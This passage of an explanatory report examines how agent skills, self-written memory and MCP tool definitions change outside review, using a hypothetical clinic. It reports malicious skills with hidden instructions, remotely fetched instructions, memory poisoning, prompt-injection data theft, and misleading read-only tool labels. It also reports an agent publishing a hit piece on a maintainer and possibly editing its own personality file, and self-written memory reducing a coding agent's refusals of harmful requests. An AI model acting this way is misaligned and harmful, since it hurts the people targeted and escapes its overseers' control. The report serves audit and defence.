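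Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains these stages with a skill for handling PDF files. Its main file refers to two others: a general reference and a guide to filling in forms. When a user wants a form filled in, the model reads the main file and then the form guide. It can also run a script from the folder to list the form's fields. When a user wants only a summary, the model can skip the form guide. What enters the model's context from the folder therefore depends on the request.

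Scripts leave less evidence in the context than written instructions do, because a script's output enters the context but its code does not. If a script checks a form and returns "Validation passed", the saved context contains those two words but not what the script checked. An auditor would also need a copy of the version of the script that ran.

Li and colleagues write the choice of skill as a function

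$$r(q, m_i) \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $q$ is now the user's request, $m_i$ is the name and description of skill $i$, and 1 means that the agent opens the skill. No fixed rule computes $r$. The model decides by comparing the request with the description, so a reviewer can read every skill without knowing which ones the agent will open.

Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for organizations, warns that with too many skills the model may choose the wrong one or miss one it needs. If a new skill's description is too broad, the agent can use it for requests that an existing skill used to handle. Adding a skill can therefore change when the agent follows an approved one, even if nobody has edited the approved one.

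Anthropic's programming interface accepts up to 20 skills per request. Each can be open or closed, so there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. As with documents, most will never occur, but testing each skill alone doesn't cover the combinations that do. Anthropic advises testing skills both alone and together, and having each author supply three to five sample requests, including some that should open the skill, some that shouldn't, and some unclear cases. A set this small will catch only frequent failures. A skill that stayed closed for one suitable request in ten would still pass five independent tests with suitable requests about 59% of the time.

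### What a reviewer of the folder can see

A reviewer can still learn a lot by reading the whole folder. Under Anthropic's checklist, reviewers read every file, run the scripts in an isolated environment, and look for passwords, outside addresses and instructions to hide actions from the user. They also consider combinations, because reading private files and sending data over the network may each be reasonable, but a skill that does both could leak the files.

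The reviewer can't tell from the folder how the model will apply the instructions to every request. *No Attack Required* (2026), a study of skills that break their own stated limits, notes that even runs of the same agent may differ in how they interpret a limit written in ordinary language. "Only delete temporary files" leaves the model to decide which files are temporary.

A skill's declared permissions may not be enough to determine which tools it can use either. The standard lets an author list the tools a skill may use but doesn't require the harness to enforce the list. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code uses the list when it authorizes tools, while Anthropic's kit for building other agents doesn't read it. A reviewer therefore has to know which harness will run the skill.

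OpenAI's earlier plugins for ChatGPT, which it retired in 2024, were easier to review than skills. Each plugin had to declare its operations in a fixed format and could perform only those operations, and OpenAI reviewed it before listing it. Li and colleagues note that plugins were also harder to write and couldn't describe a procedure with many steps. Skills are easy to write and can easily describe such procedures, but they don't have the same fixed limits on operations.

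The collection of skills can also change. Users of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that became popular in early 2026, share skills through a public registry named ClawHub. According to *VeriGrey* (2026), a paper on testing agents, the second most downloaded skill there lets an agent find and add other skills by itself. If that skill is installed, a reviewer could read every skill on the computer and find the agent using a new one the next day.

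### What "version" means for a skill

Many skills live in repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A repository keeps a history of saved states, called commits. An author can give a commit a version name, called a tag, and publish it as a release. New work usually goes onto the default branch, the repository's main line of development.

According to GitHub's documentation, *gh skill install* installs a skill's latest tagged release if the user doesn't name a version. If there is no tagged release, it installs the newest commit on the default branch, even if that commit is an unfinished change. Two of the clinic's offices could run the same command, one on Monday and the other on Thursday, and install different instructions under the same name.

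After installation, each branch has its own copy of the skill, which stays the same until someone updates it. GitHub (2026) describes silent changes between installs as a supply-chain risk, a danger that comes from other people's components. Its program records a fingerprint of each installed folder, so a later check can detect changed text even if the author kept the same version number. Users can also pin a skill to one version, but pinning is optional. GitHub doesn't verify the skills and recommends reading them before installing them.

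Other ways of distributing a skill update it without any action by the user. On Anthropic's programming interface, a request that names no version uses the latest one, so if anyone in the clinic's workspace uploads a new version, the live agent starts using it at once. In Anthropic's apps, people who receive a shared skill get the updated version the next time they use it. Organizations can instead publish skills through a central library and require an owner to approve each one, in which case every later version needs the same approval.

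Without such a rule, a skill tends to stay approved even after the text that a reviewer approved has changed. Li and colleagues observe that the permission is tied to the skill's identity, not to a particular version of its contents. The user's original consent therefore covers later edits, whether they are made by the skill's author or by someone who has taken over the author's account.

### Moltbook's four-hourly instructions

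A skill that fetches its instructions from a website has no fixed version. Moltbook's skill is the extreme case because it includes a standing instruction to fetch a page about every four hours and follow it. When Willison described Moltbook on January 30, 2026, OpenClaw users joined by sending their agent a link to a skill file, which contained commands to save four files on the user's computer.

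Moltbook's home page showed a count of 32,912 agents that day. If all of them had followed the schedule, one edit to the page could have reached every agent within hours, without any user installing or approving anything.

The page could also replace the files that users had installed. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, reproduces part of the page, which begins with instructions for the agent to compare its saved version number with the one on the site and, if there is a new version, download the skill again over the old copy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that the skill downloaded its instructions anew on every run. The agent did fetch the page on every visit, but under the instructions they reproduce, it would replace the saved files only when the version number changed.

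A reviewer who read the original files would have seen the entry and could have rejected the skill because of it. But they could not have approved what the agent would read that evening, since the site's owner might not have written it yet. After an incident, the files on the computer might be newer than the ones the agent had followed, so an auditor would need a record of what the agent fetched on each visit.

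Neither Willison nor Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that Moltbook's owner misused this power. But Anthropic warns that even a trustworthy skill can become unsafe if an outside source it relies on changes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise skill authors to put everything a skill needs in its folder and to leave updates to the marketplace.

### Snyk's scan of 3,984 skills

In February 2026 Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from the marketplaces ClawHub and skills.sh, using fixed rules combined with language models acting as judges. The scanners flagged 1,467 skills (36.8%) for at least one security issue and 534 (13.4%) for at least one critical issue. People then examined flagged skills and confirmed that 76 were malicious, about 1.9% of all those scanned. Snyk's table lists the 1,467 as skills with any security issue, which include many that only handle passwords carelessly or read outside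 web pages, although its headline calls them "malicious payloads".

The scanners sorted problems into categories. The table compares how often some of them appeared in three groups of skills.

| Category | Top 100 skills on skills.sh | All ClawHub skills | Confirmed malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or deceptive instructions | 0% | 2.6% | 91% |
| Malicious code | 0% | 5.3% | 100% |
| Suspicious downloads | 0% | 10.9% | 100% |
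| Unsafe handling of passwords and keys | 5% | 7.1% | 63% |
| Reading of third-party content | 9% | 17.7% | 54% |
| Outside sources that can control the agent at run time | 2% | 2.9% | 21% |

The last category, which Snyk calls "unverifiable dependencies", covers skills that fetch instructions or code from outside addresses, as Moltbook's does. About one in 35 ClawHub skills had such a dependency. Most of the confirmed malicious skills had none, so a reviewer could find the harmful content in the skills themselves.

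The high detection rates among malicious skills can't show how many malicious skills Snyk's scanners missed, because its staff found those 76 skills by checking ones that the scanners had flagged. Snyk nonetheless presents the rates as evidence that its scanners work. The zeros for the top 100 are better evidence that the critical categories rarely raise false alarms on popular skills. The share of ClawHub skills with hard-coded passwords and keys is also in doubt, because Snyk's February report gives 10.9% while the account by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues gives 0.7%, with the same total of 1,467.

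### Careless documentation and malice

Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, compared what skills say they do with what their files would have an agent do. They work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, and its research group, Unit 42, published a shorter account. For each of 49,943 OpenClaw skills, they used programs and a language model to extract two sets from a list of 29 capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network. The declared set $D$ came from the skill's description and other metadata. The actual set $A$ came from its code and instructions. A skill can deviate in two ways:

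$$U = A \setminus D \qquad O = D \setminus A$$

$U$ contains what a skill does without declaring it, and $O$ contains what it declares but never does. If a weather skill declares only network access but also saves files, saving files belongs to $U$. If its author copied a template that mentions passwords the skill never uses, password use belongs to $O$. Undeclared capabilities are more serious because a user who relies on the description doesn't know about them.

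Wu and colleagues found 250,706 deviations. They grouped similar ones together, and 80.0% of skills had at least one deviation in a group. The share rises to 91.0% when ungrouped deviations are included and skills with the same name are counted separately.

Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* classified the likely cause of 163,754 deviations, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest. It attributed 81.1% to oversights by developers and 18.9% to hostile intent. The 81.1% includes 8,004 deviations that the classifier couldn't place. The largest cause was documentation error, at 38.2%. The paper concludes that registries should ask developers to correct their descriptions in most cases and save security reviews for the rest.

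These are percentages of deviations, and one skill can have many. The classifier labeled 8.8% of skills as malicious. That is more than four times the share Snyk's staff confirmed, but the two figures measure different things. Wu and colleagues report a program's predictions, and nobody ran the skills to see what they did. People checked a sample of the capabilities the program extracted, but not its judgments of intent.

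A separate test gives reason for caution about those predictions. Wu and colleagues built a detector on the same method, and it scored an F1 of 0.949 on 906 skills, but most of the malicious ones were artificial. In the subset with 44 real malicious skills, the detector found 64% of them, and 74% of its warnings were correct.

The type of deviation gives some guidance about intent. The classifier judged 10% of undeclared file operations to be hostile, compared with 56% of those involving passwords and keys and 96% of undeclared instructions that try to control the agent's behavior. One real skill is hard to explain as a documentation error. It was described as a link to a messaging service, but its metadata directed the agent to use it for every question and to pass each exchange through a background script.

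If the clinic approves a skill based on its description, an undeclared ability to send patient data is a problem whether the author hid it or forgot to mention it. The method covers only what is in the folder. It can detect that a skill contacts an outside server, but it doesn't record which one and can't examine instructions the server will supply later.

### How far scanners agree

By June 2026 ClawHub had far more skills than people could review by hand. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 65,175, almost twice as many as in March. About 78% had no stars or comments. Of the skills whose text they could read, 85% mentioned at least one sensitive capability, most often running commands or using the network. A mention doesn't mean a skill is unsafe, but it is a reason to review the skill.

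ClawHub displays results from three automated scanners. One uses a language model, another searches the files for known patterns, and the third, VirusTotal, combines the results of many antivirus programs. Xiong and Zhang compared them on the 61,990 skills that all three had assessed. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446 of them.

To find out which scanner was right, two people with software security experience examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their differences by discussion. They flagged any skill with a definite problem that deserved human review, even if the skill was not malicious. The language model scanner caught 61% of the skills they flagged, VirusTotal 25%, and the pattern scanner 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

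The sample came from only 276 skills because Xiong and Zhang excluded any whose current files didn't exactly match an archived copy from March. Newer and recently edited skills are missing, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry. They do show that a clean result from all three scanners is weak evidence that a skill needs no review.

Xiong and Zhang needed the archived copy because the public repository that had held ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible during their study. Their last copy dates from March 20. If the clinic had installed a skill from ClawHub in April and wanted to investigate it in July, it would have needed its own copy of the April text.

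## Memory that the agent writes for itself

Unlike policies and skills, an agent's memory has no author except the agent and its harness. They save notes from one conversation and load them into later ones, where the notes can influence the agent's behavior just as a policy can. The clinic's memory store was empty the day before launch. A few months later, it may hold notes on nine thousand patients, and no employee has written or approved any of those notes.

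### How a note reaches a later conversation

Most memory systems repeat the same five steps, and each step can lose information about where a note came from.

1. Selection: the model, or a program in the harness, picks something to keep. Someone who later reads the store can't see what it passed over, such as a qualification in the next sentence.
2. Summarizing: a model rewrites the passage as a short statement. The speaker, the reason, the time limit and any doubt can all drop out.
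3. Storage: the harness saves the statement and may merge it with older notes or overwrite them. *HabitusMem* (2026) points out that overwriting erases the difference between a preference that has changed and one that the user has only withdrawn.
4. Retrieval: in a later session, the harness loads the whole store or searches it for notes that resemble the new request. As with policy documents, an old note can outrank the newer one that corrects it.
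5. Insertion: the harness puts the notes into the context, often as plain text. Without labels, the model may not be able to tell a patient's own words from the agent's guess. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) attributes this confusion to memory stored as undifferentiated text.

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) list what a fuller record of a note would include besides its content: who authorized it, whom and what it applies to, whether it can change, where it came from, which decisions it influenced, when the system saved it, and whether it is a fact, a preference or a rule. They report that most memory systems explicitly represent only the content. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) warns that if a system doesn't save a memory's source, anyone checking the memory later can inspect only its wording.

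Users often don't know that a note exists. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 entries from real memory stores, which found that the systems, rather than users, had created 96% of them.

### Files, databases and self-revised instructions

The simplest memory is a text file that the agent edits and the harness loads at the start of a session. Anyone with access can read every line. But unless someone keeps earlier versions, a reader can't tell when a line appeared or what it replaced.

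A file covering nine thousand patients would be too long to load, so a clinic would use a database and search it the way it searches its policy documents. In systems such as Mem0, a model extracts short facts from each conversation and the program stores each one separately. As with the policy documents, staff can read every entry without knowing which ones the agent will retrieve, and a rule can be separated from its exception.

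Some agents also revise the text that describes how they should behave, such as a personality file or a list of strategies. OpenClaw's default personality file, SOUL.md, includes an instruction for the agent to update it. A line in a personality file can affect every task, whereas a note about one patient affects the agent's work only when the harness retrieves it. The user and the agent may both edit the personality file, which doesn't show who wrote each line.

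### How a one-off request becomes a standing rule

Suppose a patient writes to the clinic in March because their phone is broken. The table follows the request through the memory.

| Stage | Text | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's message | "My phone is being repaired this week, so please text my daughter about Tuesday's visit." | Nothing |
| The agent's summary that evening | "Phone under repair. Patient wants texts sent to daughter." | The time limit and the particular visit |
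| The profile after a merge in April | "Contact preference: text the daughter." | The reason, the date and the speaker |

In June the patient books a visit they have told nobody about, and the agent texts the details to the patient's daughter. A reviewer who had opened the agent's memory store in May would have seen an ordinary contact preference and had no reason to question it.

According to *HabitusMem*, a system that only accumulates what users say can't tell an instruction for one occasion from a standing preference. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory errors, includes cases where agents treated a remembered preference as the user's default goal or applied one person's preference to a group.

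Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often summarizing gives a statement more authority than its source had. They built 350 pairs of conversation histories. In each pair, the user stated something directly in one history, while in the other the same statement came from a tool, an outside document or the assistant, and the user never adopted it. Seven memory writers, based on widely used systems, summarized the histories with each of seven language models.

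In 48 of the 49 combinations, the systems saved at least one unconfirmed statement as something like a fact, decision or standing rule from the user. The other combination avoided this only because it saved no unconfirmed statements. On average, the systems saved 26.0% of the unconfirmed statements and gave too much authority to 17.8%, or about two-thirds of those they saved.

When Zhan and colleagues required the models to keep the statement in their summaries, 55.8% of unconfirmed statements gained authority. The figure fell to 9.9% when they also told the models to preserve who said it, any uncertainty and whether the user had agreed.

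These errors can lead agents to take actions the user has not authorized. Agents did so in 50.3% of cases when given notes that didn't show their origin. In a test of the whole process from conversation to action, the rate was 16.9%, and it fell to zero when the system labeled each statement according to who had made it. Agents completed about 40% of legitimate tasks with or without the labels. However, the labeling rule treated everything from a tool as unconfirmed, which wouldn't suit a clinic whose patient records reach the agent through a tool.

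An attacker can also exploit memory by getting an agent to save harmful text in one session that steers it in later ones.

Notes without sources are also hard to correct. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an order for 7 notebooks at 4 dollars each and 9 pens at 2 dollars each. The correct total is 46 dollars, but the model has accepted a false statement that the pens cost 27 dollars altogether, so it arrives at 55. If its note contains only the 55, the model can't correct the total when it is later told that the pen cost was wrong, because it no longer has the prices. Including the prices in the note would let it recalculate.

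Kwon tested eight models with notes that had lost their source. Four confidently gave the old wrong answer, and the other four, from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined to answer. But when these last four had to fill in a required field and could not abstain, they entered the wrong value in 72% to 100% of cases, which they never did with an empty memory. Tools often have such required fields. If the clinic's messaging tool requires a phone number, an agent with a bad note may send a text that an agent with no note would not have sent.

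### Why two copies of one agent grow apart

Nobody releases a new version of a memory. It changes with use, and each copy of the agent has its own:

$$M^{(c)}_{k+1} = U\left(M^{(c)}_k, H^{(c)}_k\right)$$

Here $M^{(c)}_k$ is the memory of copy $c$ after $k$ conversations, $H^{(c)}_k$ is the history of its next conversation, and $U$ is the process of selecting, summarizing and storing. Suppose two branches of the clinic install release 14 on the same day with empty memories. Several hurried patients at one branch complain about having to confirm cancellations, and the agent saves a note that patients dislike being asked to confirm, while nobody complains at the other branch. By autumn the first copy may ask for confirmation less often, although both still have the same prompt, tools and release number.

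The two memories could differ even if both branches had the same conversations. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that the order and grouping of updates changed what a model wrote from the same experiences. On simulated household tasks, agents scored 17 to 38 points lower when a model had built their memory batch by batch than when it had summarized the same experiences all at once. An agent in daily use can't summarize all its conversations at once, because it has to update its memory as they arrive.

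A test before launch covers only $M_0$, the memory at the start. The clinic can fill it with sample notes, but those can't represent what thousands of patients will lead each copy of the agent to write. Testing with sample notes is still worth doing because a bad starting memory can cause trouble by itself. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), researchers added errors to the initial memory of a driving agent, and its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs even though the memory didn't change afterwards.

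### Agents that got worse as their memories grew

Memory often improves an agent's average performance, but in several experiments it also made agents less safe or worse at tasks they could already do.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested a coding agent's safety before and after it built up a memory. The agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through three rounds of software repair tasks and wrote strategies for itself based on its attempts. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. Without the strategies in its context, it refused 99.4% of the requests. With them, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although the model's weights hadn't changed. The result comes from one model and one memory system, so the size of the drop in refusals may differ for others.

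Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of what had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time repeated what had worked before, against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user who had been shot. Because people wrote these histories, the test measures how models react to misleading memories but not how often agents would write such memories themselves.

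Zhang and colleagues tested how self-written memory affects ability, using 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions, updating its memory after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote lessons from the whole set at once, it still solved them all. Since every solution was correct, the repeated rewriting must have caused the decline. The model grouped unlike puzzles together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied.

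Chance alone doesn't explain the decline. In ten runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates. The model solved every puzzle at least once across the ten runs without memory, but never solved 13 of them with it.

Zhang and colleagues also let coding agents inspect, revise and delete their own memories over 400 steps.

| Model | Score without memory | Highest score with memory | Score at step 400 |
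|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, so some drop from the peak was likely anyway. Comparing the first and last scores is fairer, and by that measure two models ended with lower scores than without memory, one ended with the same score, and Claude Sonnet 5 still scored higher.

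If stored lessons cause the trouble, an agent could keep records of what happened and write new lessons for each task. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested this by having agents either save their lessons or discard them after one use. With the model Llama-4-Scout, agents that discarded their lessons completed 54.7% of household tasks, versus 26.7% for agents that saved them. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Agents that discarded their lessons also did better on a shopping task with both models.

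Wang and colleagues describe how an error can persist after someone deletes the bad lesson behind it. The agent acts on the lesson, and the harness records those actions. The records remain after the lesson is deleted, and the agent can draw the same wrong lesson from them again. They call this error reproduction. Their evidence is a statistical association between earlier and later lessons, which doesn't prove that the earlier ones caused the later ones.

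When an agent with memory fails a task, the memory isn't always the cause. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined 355 runs in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model acting as judge linked 52% of these failures to a memory the agent had followed. In 70 cases the memory was wrong, in 41 it didn't apply to the task, in 45 the agent misused it, and in 28 the agent overlooked a better one. The judge found no link to memory in the other 171 failures, some of which may be due to ordinary variation between runs.

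Lee and colleagues then linked each lesson to a record of the run it came from, so that the agent could check the lesson. Of the tasks it could usually solve without memory, the agent failed 9.7% when rerun without memory, 6.5% with the lessons alone, and 4.5% with the lessons and the linked records. In these tests, the lessons made the agent more reliable overall, although they hurt its performance on some tasks.

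### Why audit and rollback fail together

Suppose the clinic learns in June that its agent has been texting the patient's daughter. Staff want an audit to find out which note caused this and where the note came from. They also want a rollback, which means finding any other messages that relied on the note and reversing its effects where they can.

Both capabilities depend on the harness saving two kinds of link at the time, one from each note to the conversation behind it and one from each action to the notes in the context. If the link to the conversation is missing, staff can't discover that the request was for one week. They can delete the note, but they can't list the messages it influenced unless the harness also linked actions to notes. According to Ding and colleagues, the two capabilities tend to be missing together because, if a system doesn't record origins, an auditor has no trail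 to follow and nobody can work out which decisions to reverse.

A June 2026 survey by Ding and colleagues classified 435 research works by the parts of the memory cycle they addressed. Retrieval appeared in 269 and writing in 200, but auditing in only 88 and rollback in 27. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after a memory went bad, or what it cost. Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback and similar subjects, so the low number for rollback probably isn't due to a lack of searching. The survey counted only research, so it doesn't measure how many commercial products have these features.

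Even 27 may be too high for a case like the clinic's, because the figure combines restoring an earlier memory, undoing a half-finished task and reversing an effect on the outside world. The clinic can restore the March version of a note but can't take back a text message it has already sent.

Ding and colleagues looked at public documentation for AI products. Assistants such as ChatGPT let users view and delete saved memories, but the documentation rarely describes a way to see which memories were derived from other memories, or which outside actions a memory influenced. Deleting a note may therefore leave a summary that still contains it.

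Ding and colleagues also ran a small test with 15 duties, such as recording a deletion, refusing a task after its permission had lapsed, and logging a rollback. Three memory systems that stored the full text of events each fulfilled 7 duties. Two that stored extracted facts fulfilled 4 and 3, and one of these revealed a billing address that the user had deleted. A program written to follow the test's rules fulfilled all 15. All five memory systems used the same small language model. A stronger model might have done better, but it still couldn't have reported a permission change that the system didn't save.

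### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a code change to Matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, rejected it. The agent's account then published a 1,100-word post attacking Shambaugh's character and linked to it in a comment that included the line "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The account later posted an apology.

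Shambaugh investigated the attack in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Public GitHub data showed that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours and that the attack appeared eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that a program was running by itself. The data couldn't show what the program had read, so Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to come forward with the history of its SOUL.md file.

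According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator did so anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The operator had set the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work, and manage its own schedule. Most of their messages were a few words long, such as "respond how you want". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they told the agent afterwards to act more professionally.

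The Shamblog reproduces the SOUL.md file that the operator supplied. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, to support free speech, and not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. It also had instructions not to be an "asshole" or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. It included a request that the agent tell the user if it changed the file, and ended with an invitation to update the file as the agent learned who it was.

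Nobody has established whether the agent edited the file. The operator didn't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" appeared or changed. They said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, where it could have picked up ideas from other agents' posts. Shambaugh thought some misspelled lines, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", sounded human, while many others read like a model's writing. His best guess was that the operator wrote several lines and the agent added or changed some.

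The rest of the evidence is also thin. Shambaugh had no activity logs from outside GitHub, and he noted that the operator might have made up both the statement and the file. The agent posted a matching copy of the file, but without the last several lines. The operator's statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say", which is apparently missing a "not". Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it or prompted a chatbot to write it.

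A dated copy of SOUL.md from before the attack would have shown which lines were in force that day, and a record of who made each edit would have shown whether the agent wrote them. To test whether those lines caused the attack, an investigator would also have to find out which model wrote the post, because the operator had switched among models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did.

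### Readable notes and changed weights

An agent that learns from use has to store what it learns, and the main alternative to text is the model's own weights. A fair argument for text memory is that weights are much harder to inspect. Anyone can find "Don't stand down" in SOUL.md within a minute, but nobody can find an equivalent line by reading a set of weights. Ding and colleagues add that a fact stored in weights can't be deleted like an entry in a database, and that it is hard to trace a behavior to the update that caused it. A developer can restore a saved copy of the old weights, but this discards everything the model has learned since.

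Storing what an agent learns in its weights doesn't avoid the safety problem either. Shao and colleagues tested models trained on data they had generated themselves, and all of the models had become less safe. In two models tracked during training, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

So if the clinic wants an agent that learns, text is the better choice for an auditor. But an auditor can read a note without knowing how it will affect the agent. The coding agent in Shao's experiment wrote its strategies while repairing software, and a reviewer looking for dangerous instructions might have found nothing to reject. Reading the clinic's notes once, at a minute per patient, would take 150 hours, and the agent would change some of them in the meantime.

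The clinic can reduce the work by limiting what memory can affect. It could let the agent save only a few kinds of information, such as a preferred time of day, with a date and a link to the conversation for each entry. It could also program the messaging tool to take phone numbers only from the patient's record. A mistaken note about the daughter might then remain in memory, but the agent couldn't use it to send a text.

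## Tool definitions supplied through the Model Context Protocol

An outside company supplies the definition of the clinic's messaging tool and can rewrite it at any time. The agent receives the definition through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024 and the other major model providers have since adopted. When the MCP project released a new specification in July 2026, it reported that developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

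### From the tool list to a tool call

An MCP client is the part of the harness that communicates with a server. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page on the official specification site, defines the messages they exchange. For the clinic, an exchange goes as follows.

1. The client sends the messaging company's server a request named `tools/list`.
2. The server returns its tool definitions. In each one, a schema sets out the inputs that the tool accepts.
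3. Someone at the clinic approves the tool. The harness handles this step by itself, and the protocol has no message for it.
4. The harness puts the definition into the model's context, next to the definitions of the clinic's own tools.
5. When a patient needs a text, the model requests the tool. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and inputs, the server sends the text, and the harness adds the server's result to the context.

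A simple definition for the messaging tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_text",
  "description": "Send a text message to a customer.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "phone": { "type": "string" },
      "message": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["phone", "message"]
  }
}
```

Some MCP servers are programs that people install on their own computers. A reviewer can read the tool definitions in the installed copy, and they usually stay the same until someone updates it. The messaging company, however, runs its server on its own machines, so the clinic sees only what the server returns in response to each request.

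### How a description steers the agent

The specification defines a tool's description as human-readable text about what the tool does. The model also reads the description and uses it to decide when to call the tool and what inputs to give it. The description therefore shapes the model's behavior, even if its author thinks of it as documentation. For example, if a server keeps something for a limited time, such as a shopping basket, the specification itself advises the server's developers to state the time limit in the tool's description so that the model can take it into account.

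Suppose the messaging company also serves garages and hair salons, whose customers often don't recognize the texts they get. The company adds a sentence to the description: "Include the reason for the appointment." This helps the garages, but the clinic's agent may start naming medical procedures in texts that a patient's family could read. The clinic hasn't changed anything, and the code that sends the texts is the same.

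In one test from *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai and add them to a travel plan. The ticket tool accepted either a station's name or its code. The agent searched for all trains between the two cities and got full marks. Liu and colleagues then had a language model edit the tool as a developer might, adding a price filter and a note that another tool could look up station codes. With this version, the agent looked up the codes first and searched only between one station in each city, and its score fell to 5 out of 10.

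The edited tool still worked, and nothing in the new text was false. The agent's new first step was the one mentioned in the note, although this is a single case and the model made two edits at once.

### What the user approves

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It also recommends that clients make clear which tools the model can use and ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. The specification's overview page is stricter, saying that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But the same page gives "must" its formal meaning only when it is in capitals, and here it is lowercase. The page also says that the protocol can't enforce its security principles, so it is up to whoever builds the client to include an approval step.

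In practice, approval often happens only once. Most clients treat installing a server as a sign that the user trusts it and make no further distinctions, according to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog. The clinic can't sensibly ask patients to approve each call, so a developer would probably approve the messaging tool when connecting the server, and the agent would then send texts by itself.

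The person approving a tool may also see less text than the model receives. A definition can include a short display title, and a developer could approve a tool called "Text messages" without opening its description.

A definition can affect whether a client asks for approval. Servers can attach hints, called annotations, that classify a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. A client may skip approval for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. If a server changed a tool's hint to read-only, a client that relied on the hint might stop asking for approval. The specification requires clients to distrust annotations unless they trust the server because, as the blog post explains, a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway.

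The same post points out that a tool's risk depends on the agent's other tools. It refers to what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker may be able to use indirect prompt injection to steal private data from an agent that has all three. The clinic's agent has them by design, because it looks up patient records, reads whatever people write to it, and sends texts. A developer who considers only the messaging tool's definition would miss this combination.

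### Why a change notice doesn't ask for consent

A server that offers change notifications should send a short notice to every subscribed client when its tool list changes. The notice doesn't describe the change. The client treats its stored copy of the list as out of date, requests the list again, and receives the new definitions. The specification's diagram of the exchange ends there, with no step in which anyone approves the new definitions.

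The notice is meant to keep the client's copy current. Without it, an agent might request a tool that no longer exists or omit an input that the server now requires. But the person who gave consent agreed to the text they saw at the time, and after the refresh the agent may be using a definition that nobody at the clinic has read.

The specification permits but doesn't require a client to compare the old and new definitions and ask the user for approval again. If the client stores approvals by tool name, the approval of `send_text` carries over to whatever description the server supplies under that name, much as a user's consent to a skill can cover later edits.

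### What the July 2026 specification changed

The current Model Context Protocol specification is dated July 28, 2026, and in late November it was still the newest version in the project's blog index, *21 posts tagged mcp*. The project's *Key Changes* page compares it with the November 2025 version. The project revised the specification mainly to make large servers easier to run, but several of the changes also help auditors.

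Under the old version, a client opened a session with a server, and the server could give different tool lists to different connections. The new version has no sessions, and a server must not vary its list by connection or because of earlier requests on the same connection. A reviewer who requests the list with the clinic's credentials should therefore get the same list the agent would get at that moment. The list may still depend on what the credentials permit, so a reviewer who logs in with their own account might see different tools.

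Servers must also give each list a time-to-live, the number of milliseconds for which a client can treat its copy as fresh. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) proposed this partly because clients could not tell a list that changes once a day from one that changes every second. An auditor can use this value to estimate how old the agent's copy may have been.

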